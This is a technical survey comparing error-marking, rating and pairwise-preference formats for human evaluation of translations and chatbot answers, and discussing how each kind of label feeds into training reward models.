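On the shortest segments, annotators agreed clearly more when they simply chose the better output than when they used pointwise MQM. On the longest segments, this advantage disappeared in Chinese–English and reversed in English–German. The decline isn't smooth, since the middle third sometimes did worse than the longest, and each third contains only 34 to 74 segments. But chatbot answers often run to several hundred words, and if the pattern holds for them, the case for choosing without itemising errors is weakest for the kind of output developers most often use it on.

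Side-by-side comparison seems to improve agreement more when both translations are good. For the two top-ranked systems, alpha rose from 0.156 under pointwise MQM to 0.241 under side-by-side MQM in Chinese–English, and from 0.115 to 0.264 in English–German. Both gains were larger than those for the study's other groups of system pairs, though only slightly in English–German. A policy late in training also produces mostly good outputs that differ in small ways.

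The formats also led to different winners. Pointwise MQM and the side-by-side choice ranked a pair of segments the same way only 57% of the time in Chinese–English and 54% in English–German, counting shared ties as agreement. When only one factor changed, agreement was 62% to 65%. Even with the same annotators, a developer's choice of format would therefore change a large share of the preference labels.

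### Marking the same mistake twice

Two translations of a news report might both call the coronavirus the "new crown" virus, a word-for-word rendering of the Chinese, and an annotator might mark the error in only one. To measure how often this happens, Song and colleagues took the errors that each annotator had marked in wording shared by two translations and calculated the percentage that the annotator had marked in both.

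| Same error marked in both translations | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, pairs shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese–English, pairs never shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German, pairs shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English–German, pairs never shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Pointwise agreement is surprisingly low. Professional translators who marked an error in one Chinese–English translation usually failed to mark the same error in another.

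About half of the improvement also appears in pairs that annotators never saw together. Song and colleagues think side-by-side work may have sharpened the translators' standards in general, but an extra year of experience or any change in how the work was organised could have done the same. Subtracting the gain for pairs never shown together leaves about 21 percentage points in Chinese–English and 16 in English–German, which is a safer estimate of the effect of seeing both translations.

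Consistent marking makes ties more common, because shared errors cancel out. Under pointwise MQM, 7% of segment pairs tied in each language direction. Under side-by-side MQM, 17% tied in Chinese–English and 12% in English–German. Under the plain choice, the figures were 19% and 16%. Many of the preferences calculated from pointwise MQM therefore probably result from uneven marking.

Consistency rose much more than alpha, especially in Chinese–English, because consistency measures whether an annotator treats both translations alike, while alpha measures agreement between annotators. Two consistent annotators may still notice different errors and prefer different translations. Seeing the outputs together removes one source of noise but does little to resolve disagreements about what counts as an error or how serious it is.

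The second time, the Chinese–English translators marked 26% fewer errors in total but 28% more major ones, which raised the major share from 21% to 36%. Some of this change came from reclassifying errors, for instance from terminology to accuracy. But when the researchers read 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the pointwise round. A mistake may be easier to spot next to a translation that gets the same passage right. Agreement improved most in English–German, where the major share stayed at 25%, so the new major errors can't be the main reason for better agreement.

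For ranking whole systems, the format mattered much less. All three formats gave the same winner in every Chinese–English pair and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the fifth, the plain side-by-side choice favoured the other system by a margin that could easily be chance. In Song and colleagues' own significance tests, plain choices separated eight of the ten system pairs at the 5% level, while each MQM format separated six. These results give little support to their worry that plain choices miss subtle differences because ties are frequent.

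### Three translations on a screen

*Contrastive ESA* varies how many translations annotators see at once, but always has them mark error spans and then give a score from 0 to 100. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators annotate 97 English–Japanese segments, each translated by nine machine translation systems and a human. The screen showed one, two, three or four translations at a time, and two sets of annotators independently completed all the annotations.

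| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which saved 31% of the time and brought the annotators' scores 3 points closer together. Annotators saved time by reading the original once for several translations, but part of the saving may also come from less thorough work, because they marked about a fifth fewer errors. The saving also varied by material. Time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news, but went from 55 to 56 seconds for social media posts.

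The drop in disagreement is less convincing. There is no obvious reason why three translations should work better than both two and four, whose 19.0 points are within the margin of error of the single-translation figure. The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, from 22.4 points when annotators saw one translation at a time to 18.7 when they saw three. Disagreement fell by 15% and this gap by 17%, so the scores may not distinguish systems any better. Zouhar and colleagues tested this more directly by checking how well a ranking based on part of the data matched the full ranking. The correlation was 0.802 with one translation, 0.813 with three, and slightly lower than either with two or four. Annotators who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent when they saw three per screen than when they saw one.

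Showing outputs together could also introduce bias, because a decent translation may look worse beside an excellent one. Here, appearing beside stronger translations lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average, and its position on the screen made very little difference.

A separate, smaller trial still showed annotators one translation at a time and changed only the instructions and the scale. The new scale described what each range of scores means in practice, so that 45 to 60, for example, means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. The gap between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as when they were shown three translations. They also marked more errors (3.5 per segment, up from 2.8) and took 11% longer. Because the guidelines, tutorial and colours changed along with the score descriptions, the trial can't separate their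 effects. But it suggests that explaining the scale better can improve agreement about as much as side-by-side presentation.

### Rating and comparing paintings

The most careful recent test in the holistic row of the grid is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, in which 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists assigned to each of three genres. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities and could call a tie.

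To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into implied choices. An expert who rated one painting 4 and another 3 was counted as choosing the first. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for implied ones. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they chose directly and on 29% when their choices were inferred from ratings.

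This is a modest advantage for comparing, and some of it may have other causes. The experts always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better when they compared them. A five-point scale also forces many ties that the experts may not have intended. On the other hand, the experts could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout, which raters often can't do in practice.

The study also reports a larger gap between the experts' complete rankings, which agreed much better when built from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1). But each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality and received only one rating from each expert. The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours in total and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated 0.860 with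 the whole panel's, while the averaged ratings of three experts reached 0.910 in about a fifth of the working time. Each correlation is measured against the panel ranking from its own format, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that comparing is the efficient way to rank 50 paintings.

There is less evidence of this kind for chatbot answers. HelpSteer2's raw kappas were nearly identical for ratings and preferences. An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), found that ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses led to conflicting preferences in about 60% of cases. Ties seem to account for much of the conflict. People gave two responses equal ratings 40.8% of the time but called them equal in 30.9% of direct comparisons. When the ratings differed, the direct comparison favored the higher-rated response more often than not.

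Ties became rarer in this study when people compared outputs directly, but more common in the translation study, probably because the scoring scales differed. A coarse rating can't capture a small difference, while a single comma can change an MQM penalty by a tenth of a point.

### Are people better at comparing than at rating?

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 proposed a law of comparative judgment. He assumed that how good something seems to a person varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. If m(A) and m(B) are the typical values for two items and s is the spread of the difference between them, then

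P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses the sigmoid function instead. Thurstone's law is a way to build a scale out of choices. It doesn't establish that choices are more reliable than ratings, though Thurstone suspected that they were.

It is reasonable to think so because annotators comparing two items don't need an internal standard for what a 4 out of 5 looks like, and a strict annotator is equally strict with both. But severity also largely cancels out when one person scores both items separately. According to AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, an overview from an English exam board, critics of comparative judgment complain that its supporters usually cite only Thurstone and one other psychologist, Donald Laming.

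Exam boards care about this question because two examiners often give the same essay different marks. Published studies of comparative judgment typically report reliabilities above 0.8 or 0.9, far higher than ordinary essay marking. *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator, tested whether comparison itself explains the improvement. Teams of 12 to 15 history examiners each ranked 60 answers to an exam question by comparing them with one another and with sample answers. A smaller team had marked the same answers individually with a mark scheme. Across three questions, the average correlation with the principal examiner's ranking was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the examiners who ranked answers had never marked that paper, which may have hidden some benefit of ranking.

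The same examiners also compared pairs of answers online, and the resulting scale had a reliability of almost 0.9. But that scale pooled about 25 judgments per answer from the whole team, while the correlations of 0.59 and 0.57 are for individual examiners.

Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated these explanations using English essays that 17 people had marked. According to Holmes and colleagues, Benton and Gallacher used the marks to simulate a comparison study. For each pair of essays that a real judge had compared, they picked the winner from one marker's scores, using a different marker for each judge. The simulated comparisons predicted pupils' results on related tests at least as well as the real ones. The benefit came from combining many people's judgments, and asking them to compare essays seemed to add nothing.

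These results may not carry over fully to translation. Two translations of a sentence share most of their wording, so their differences stand out when they appear together, whereas two pupils' essays share little beyond the question. In Song and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the gain in consistent error marking was smaller for pairs with less text in common. Chatbot answers to an open question are probably more like the essays, and short factual answers more like the translations.

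### What the same budget buys

If combining judgments matters so much, a cheaper format can win even when each judgment is less reliable, because the savings pay for more annotators. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k annotators when a single annotator's reliability is r:

pooled reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three annotators using pointwise MQM in Chinese–English, with r = 0.218, would have a pooled reliability of 0.654 / 1.436, or about 0.46.

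The number of extra annotators a budget can pay for depends on how long the side-by-side choice takes. In a preprint from February 2025, Song and colleagues estimated that choosing costs about a third less than pointwise MQM. In the published version, they replaced this estimate with an analysis of annotation times. Per translation, choosing takes about 60% less time than pointwise MQM, and side-by-side MQM takes about 20% more.

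If choosing takes a third less time than marking errors, 4.5 people can choose in the total time 3 people spend marking. The saving relative to side-by-side MQM is larger with the published times. Three people marking errors side by side take a total of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 times as long as one pointwise annotator. Each person choosing takes only 0.4 times as long as that annotator, so nine people can choose in the same total time.

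| Annotators per pair | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 3 using pointwise MQM | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 3 using side-by-side MQM | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 choosing (a third cheaper) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 9 choosing (same time as 3 using side-by-side MQM) | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Choosing beats pointwise MQM on either estimate of the time it saves. Against side-by-side MQM, the English–German result depends on which estimate is used. If choosing saves only a third of the time, error marking is slightly ahead, at 0.63 against 0.59. With the published times, choosing is well ahead. The two methods break even at about 5.3 people choosing for every 3 marking errors, so choosing has to take less than about 56% as long as error marking to come out ahead, and according to the published times it takes 33% as long.

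This calculation treats alpha as the reliability of a single annotator, which is only approximately right for labels with three categories. It also assumes that the additional annotators are as good as the original ones and that their mistakes are independent, so it ignores any shared preference for longer or more fluent translations. The result also depends on the alphas, which are uncertain. If the alpha for choosing were 0.30 instead of 0.24, the break-even point would move to about four people.

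Essay marking provides a test of whether averaging markers' scores raises reliability as much as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had experienced markers give essays two quick scores, one for content and organisation and one for technical accuracy. Reliability was 0.63 with one marker and 0.90 with five, as the formula predicts. That match is weak evidence, because the method used to estimate reliability makes similar assumptions about averaging. But the quick scores' correlation with the pupils' marks on another essay also rose, from 0.62 with one marker to 0.73 with five, close to the value of about 0.74 that test theory would predict if reliability had improved as much as the formula implies.

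The same study compared what different methods achieve for a given amount of work. Each method used a different set of 150 essays.

| Method | Hours per 1,000 essays | Correlation with another essay |
|---|---|---|
| One marker with a detailed mark scheme | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Three markers giving quick scores | 157 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparisons, 4 per essay | 122 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparisons, 6 per essay | 183 | 0.66 |
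| Paired comparisons, 10 per essay | 304 | 0.71 |

Three quick scores took about as long as one detailed score and did better, by a statistically significant margin. Paired comparisons took nearly twice as long to match the quick scores, and the differences between those two methods could be due to chance. Quick scoring rates each output separately on a few items, which makes it a compromise between MQM and pairwise choice. These experiments include no comparable trial for translations or chatbot answers, where a short list of separate scores from several people might compete with both.

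Which method is faster also depends on how many outputs developers have for each prompt. A penalty from pointwise MQM can be compared with the penalty of any other translation of the same text, whereas a choice covers only one pair. If one pointwise MQM annotation is the unit of time, a choice between two translations takes 0.8 units. With two translations per text, choosing takes 0.8 units and marking both takes 2. With four translations, choosing between all six pairs takes 4.8 units and marking each translation once takes 4. With ten, choosing takes 36 units and marking takes 10. Comparing only some of the pairs takes less time, but developers then have to infer the remaining preferences from a fitted model such as Bradley-Terry.

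## Do labels that annotators agree on measure the right thing?

The crowdworkers in Freitag and colleagues' translation study seem to have shared a bias. Some of the human translations paraphrased the original instead of following its wording. Crowdworkers ranked these paraphrases low, whereas professional translators ranked them above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. If so, hiring more crowdworkers wouldn't have corrected the ranking.

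### What overall scores leave out

For chatbots, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment that collected both overall scores and error marks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group rated each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to whether it contained each of ten types of error:

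- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or actions beyond a chatbot's scope
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

Both groups saw two responses at a time, so side-by-side presentation can't explain differences between their labels.

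Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Each error type's weight is the expected drop in the overall score when a response contains that error. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Four error types had no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, so this doesn't mean that people tolerate them.

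People may have given factual errors little weight because they cared more about getting an answer, or because they didn't notice the errors. The regression can't separate these explanations. It probably also understates how much factual errors mattered, because they were marked less reliably and a regression tends to give less weight to anything measured badly. Agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. The reason for the low weight makes little difference to a reward model trained on the overall scores, since a false statement lowers a response's score only slightly in either case.

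### The same bias in error marks

Having annotators mark individual errors would help if they noticed what the others had missed, but the experiment gives two reasons to doubt that they did.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some "distractors", responses by the same model to a different prompt. For example, a recipe shown under a question about bicycle repair is irrelevant, but its facts are still true. Annotators correctly marked the distractors as less relevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

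Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of separate qualities. Some of the factual-error marks can be explained without it. If a description of a vacuum cleaner appears under the specifications of a toaster, an annotator could reasonably think it gets the toaster wrong. But a mismatched prompt can't make a response contradict itself, so the extra marks for self-contradiction are better evidence of a halo effect.

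The second reason concerns tone. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious or assertive and again had crowdworkers mark errors, without showing them these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of about 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
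|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. A reward based on the crowdworkers' marks would therefore favour an assertive tone, which hid errors best. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either many of them didn't, or they checked only what sounded doubtful.

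Tone also affected how people marked errors that need no outside knowledge to spot, such as repetition. Crowdworkers marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. For responses generated without an instruction about tone, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%.

The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing and sampled only about 50 to 60 responses for each instruction. With samples that small, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be.

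Voting can discard errors that only some annotators notice. Hosking and colleagues combined four annotators' marks by majority, counting ties as half. Suppose each annotator independently has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular false statement. At least one of the four will notice it 68% of the time, but three or more will do so only 5% of the time. Preference data can lose information in a similar way. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair in HelpSteer2, so they could have dropped the answer of an annotator who had looked up a claim and found it false. With error marks, developers can avoid this loss by keeping every mark and having another person check it.

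These results come from 2023 models, and there seems to be no published replication with current models and independent experts. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so the gap could have shrunk or grown. Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained, well-motivated annotators would reduce the problem. The way professional translators handled the paraphrases supports this, but it doesn't show that experts can resist a confident tone.

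### Faults and merits with no place on the list

Even an expert who notices a fault needs a place in the annotation scheme to record it. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* by making documents incoherent on purpose. They took English texts that nine machine translation systems and a human had translated into Korean, and combined segments by different translators into mixed versions, so names, terms and formality could change from one segment to the next. Ten professional translators annotated the mixed and ordinary documents with ESA, without knowing which was which.

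The mixed documents scored no worse than the ordinary ones, averaging 86.9 out of 100 compared with 86.1, and had nearly the same number of errors per segment (2.37 and 2.31). But the inconsistency was easy to see. When three other raters saw 102 pairs of matching passages, they identified the ordinary passage as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the annotation scheme is at fault. ESA collects marks and scores for each segment, but these flaws were in how the segments fit together. Agreement didn't reveal the problem either, since alpha for individual segments was slightly higher in the mixed documents (0.23) than in the ordinary ones (0.15).

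This doesn't prove that an overall preference would have caught the problem. The three raters answered a specific question about consistency, and nobody asked them which passage was better. Kim and colleagues also tested only one language pair and didn't try MQM with categories for document-level errors, which might have caught it.

Adding categories helps only with faults that somebody has foreseen, and it makes the list longer. Popov and colleagues, who designed RATE, complain that MQM has no category for tautologies but has several that overlap, such as those for ambiguous content and unclear references. With WMT's weights, the choice between overlapping categories rarely affects the score, but it would matter if a developer weighted categories differently or trained a separate reward model for each one. Popov and colleagues also argue that MQM and ESA favour accuracy over fluency, which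 can decide the winner. In their data, the human translation ranked first of eight for fluency but third for accuracy.

A list of errors also affects what annotators pay attention to. In the chatbot experiment, the people who marked errors also gave an overall score. For almost every error type, their scores followed the error marks more closely than did the scores from the group that never saw the list. This focus helps if the list covers what matters, but it may draw attention away from anything the list leaves out.

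An error list can only take points away, so a translator who finds an ingenious equivalent for a pun gets the same score as one who produces something flat but correct. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) found that student evaluators using MQM rated nearly 60% of human literary translations as no better than machine translations. With best-worst scaling, in which evaluators pick the best and worst of several options, the students identified the human translations 80% to 100% of the time.

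Best-worst scaling is both holistic and comparative, so either feature could explain its advantage. The result also assumes that the human translations were better. MQM doesn't always undervalue good human work. In Freitag and colleagues' news data, professionals using MQM put the human translations clearly ahead. The undervaluing is probably worst when quality depends on style and the annotators are inexperienced. Rubrics can award points for merits, but only for those the rubric writers thought to include.

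### What sways an overall preference

An overall judgment can reflect any merit or fault, including ones that shouldn't count. In the chatbot experiment, overall scores correlated strongly with how assertive a response sounded to a third group of annotators (0.68) and less strongly with how complex its language was (0.53). This may be because good answers sound more confident, but there is some evidence that tone itself affects scores. Responses written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than usual, and those written under the cautious one scored lowest. Scores also rose with length until repetition became a problem.

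Other papers report similar influences on annotators. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which longer responses were over-represented among the preferred ones and annotators favoured sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) cites evidence that lists, bold type and emojis sway human annotators.

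The effects can be small, though. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed human preference data and found that preferred responses were only slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone. Refusals hardly affected preferences in that data, whereas they mattered more than any other error to Hosking's raters. This may be because Hosking and colleagues counted only refusals of reasonable requests, and people may well prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous.

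*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, jargon and vagueness had a weak negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a stronger, positive correlation with trained models' preferences (0.36). Training can exaggerate a slight tendency in the labels or introduce a new one, so a chatbot's wordiness doesn't prove that annotators wanted it.

A preference for longer responses isn't always a bias, because the longer response may contain a useful step that the shorter one leaves out. To measure length bias, researchers need pairs that differ in length but not in substance. Balancing the lengths in a dataset can remove information about quality.

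The order of the responses can also affect which one annotators prefer. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have been fresher in annotators' minds, or that stronger models may have written it more often. Showing the responses in random order would turn an order effect into noise, which averaging can reduce. Random order doesn't do this for the effects of confidence or length, because a response is just as confident and just as long in either position.

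### The cheapest way to do the job

Annotators who want to finish quickly have a different shortcut under each scheme. When marking errors, they can leave text unmarked, which saves them from checking facts, choosing a span and judging its severity. An unmarked passage looks plausible because most text contains no errors.

Careful error annotation is demanding. Hosking and colleagues paid annotators twice as much to check a pair of responses for errors as to score it overall. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, only two of 24 recruited participants completed the error-marking task, and those two sometimes marked an expression in one translation but not in another.

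Many errors go unmarked. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and expert annotators who reviewed them found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries (26%). The original annotators may not have been lazy, since professional translators who reread their own work for *MQM Re-Annotation* also found many errors they had missed the first time.

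Annotators can also mark too much. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error marks by crowdworkers and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Highlighting a doubtful passage is quicker than checking whether it is wrong, and it makes the annotator appear diligent.

Annotators giving an overall preference can save time by skimming both responses and choosing on first impression. The resulting label looks the same as one based on ten minutes of fact-checking. First impressions favour qualities visible at a glance, such as length, neat formatting and a confident tone. Under both schemes, hurried annotators are therefore lenient towards faults that take effort to find.

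### Can planted errors or duplicates catch it?

Leaving errors unmarked is the easier shortcut to detect, because a developer can alter a number or a name in a correct text and see whether the annotator marks it. *Pearmut* (2026) presents translation evaluation software that supports checks of this kind. Researchers can specify an error span that annotators should find, a score they should give, or a deliberately bad translation that they should rate below another.

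These checks also give a rough estimate of how much an annotator misses. Someone who finds 12 of 20 planted errors probably misses about 40% of similar ones, though with only 20 errors the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, so the annotator may miss more of them. An annotator who highlights everything would pass, so developers also need passages without errors to catch false alarms.

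Including obviously bad responses can help identify the worst preference annotators. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) traced 54 choices of a clearly worse chatbot reply to seven crowdworkers, whose agreement with other annotators was below chance on average. But such checks are easy to pass, because annotators can see at a glance that a response is about the wrong topic. Annotators in the chatbot experiment rated distractors below the other response over 97% of the time, but their colleagues still missed most factual errors in confident answers.

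When two responses are both reasonable, a careless choice looks like an honest difference of opinion. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four committed students to judge answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, yet their agreement was low, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.27. A developer who removed people for disagreeing could lose conscientious annotators. But careless votes can also distort a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a public chatbot ranking with random ones, two of the three models they tracked moved by five places.

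Duplicates avoid the need for a correct answer. The annotator judges some pairs twice, and the developer counts how often the choices match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared this method with having an expert label the same pairs. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest:

chance of matching the expert = 1/2 + cη/2

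chance of repeating one's own choice = 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

Here c measures how clear-cut the pairs are for both the annotator and the expert, and δ measures how inconsistent an attentive annotator is. Suppose that in each pair 60% of people prefer one response, and the expert's choices follow the same odds. A fully attentive annotator will then match the expert 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With a 90–10 split, they will match 82% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 choices to assess one annotator, even under optimistic assumptions.

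Duplicates work better for close choices, provided that attentive people repeat their choices. If attentive people do so 90% of the time, those who choose at random stand out quickly. But participants in the October study of chatbots with memory repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all paying attention, duplicates would be no more informative than expert checks on pairs with an 80–20 split.

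More seriously, the model treats inattention as random. An annotator who always picks the longer response will get a perfect score on duplicates and agree with every other annotator who has the same habit. Duplicates can therefore detect random clicking but not a consistent reliance on first impressions.

To catch that shortcut, a developer could include pairs in which the better answer makes a worse first impression. One response might be short, plain and correct, and the other long, well formatted and confident, with a planted false statement that annotators can look up. Anyone who repeatedly chose the false answer would be relying on appearances or failing to check. This test works only when an answer can be factually wrong, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether someone who prefers one poem to another has read both.

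## Do reward models learn more from error labels or from preferences?

Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that their labels are useful for training, and even noisy labels can be very useful if the training method suits them. No published experiment seems to compare a reward model trained on severity-weighted human error marks with one trained on human preferences between the same outputs. Several experiments since 2023 come close, but each also changes something else, such as where in the text the reward is applied or which model does the judging.

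### How each kind of label becomes a reward

Written as a formula, the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was, on a scale m from 1 to 3, developers can build that into the loss in two ways:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

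Suppose annotators rate the chosen response "much better" (m = 3) but the model scores it only 1 point higher than the rejected one. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The scaled loss in effect counts the pair three times, while the margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well over 3 points.

For ratings, the model predicts the annotators' number directly, and the loss is the squared error:

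loss = (predicted rating − annotators' rating)²

If annotators rated several attributes, the model predicts all of them and the loss is averaged across them. Developers could also use an MQM penalty as the target. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the prediction can be interpreted without comparing it to another response's score. For example, on the 0 to 4 scale in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, 4 means a perfectly helpful response.

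For error spans, each token (a word or part of a word) can have its own reward, which depends on the severity of the span it belongs to:

reward of token t = w(severity at t)

With MQM weights, w is 0 for correct text, −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one.

For rubrics, a verifier checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

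reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They give essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for the boiling-point question has two essential criteria (water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the boiling point falls with altitude) and an optional one (gives a reason). The short, correct answer meets both essential criteria and gets 2/2.3, or 0.87. The longer answer meets only the first, and arguably the optional one too, since it gives a reason for its false claim. Its reward is 0.43 or 0.57, depending on how the verifier treats that reason.

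Developers can convert rubric totals into preferences, as they can error penalties, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they can't recover rubric labels from a preference. This is a good reason to collect itemised labels, but converted preferences may be worse than preferences collected directly. In early experiments on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that preferences calculated from ratings worked comparatively poorly for Bradley-Terry training. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and comparing the ratings hides those preferences.

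### Ratings against preferences

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to compare the two formats on the same prompts and responses. All their reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested each on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Labels and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
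| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 |
| Preferences, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of each preference. The best single-format models differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.9 points for a score of 93 on this many tasks. Training on ratings first and preferences second worked better than either alone. The researchers gained the final 0.4 points without new labels by taking the change in the model's parameters during the second stage and extending it by about half.

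This comparison is weaker evidence about itemising than it may seem, because a helpfulness rating is a holistic judgment, just like a preference. The five-attribute model comes closest to itemising and did slightly worse, but two of its attributes (complexity and verbosity) aren't faults, and annotators didn't mark spans or severities. The data also weren't perfectly matched. Removing contested and near-tied pairs left 6,766 preferences for training, so the regression models probably learned from more labelled responses.

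In the same study, richer labels did not always help. Annotators had explained in writing why they preferred one response. Models trained to write such an explanation before choosing scored 88.1, while models trained in the same way to name only the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the explanations were free-form.

A year later, the same group at NVIDIA moved towards itemised labels in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators had written paragraphs of feedback about individual responses, and a language model extracted yes-or-no judgments from this feedback, such as whether the information was accurate or the code readable. The researchers kept a judgment only if every annotator of that response had made a similar one, which cut the total from 1.2 million to about 100,000. They report that reward models trained on these judgments can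 outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses.

That is better evidence for itemising errors than the 2024 comparison provides, though the labels don't record how severe each error is, and the strict filter may explain part of the gain. The filter also discards any fault that only one careful annotator noticed. In a check of 126 samples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted labels, so the extraction was fairly accurate.

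### Putting the penalty on the faulty words

Unlike ratings and preferences, error spans mark where each fault is. In the chatbot's longer answer about boiling water, an MQM annotator would give 5 penalty points to "higher" and 1 to "thiner". Developers can add these up and give the policy a single reward at the end of the text, or they can apply each penalty at the word with the error.

| | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain it boils at a" | "higher" | "temperature, because the air is" | "thiner." |
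|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Penalties on the faulty words | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1 |

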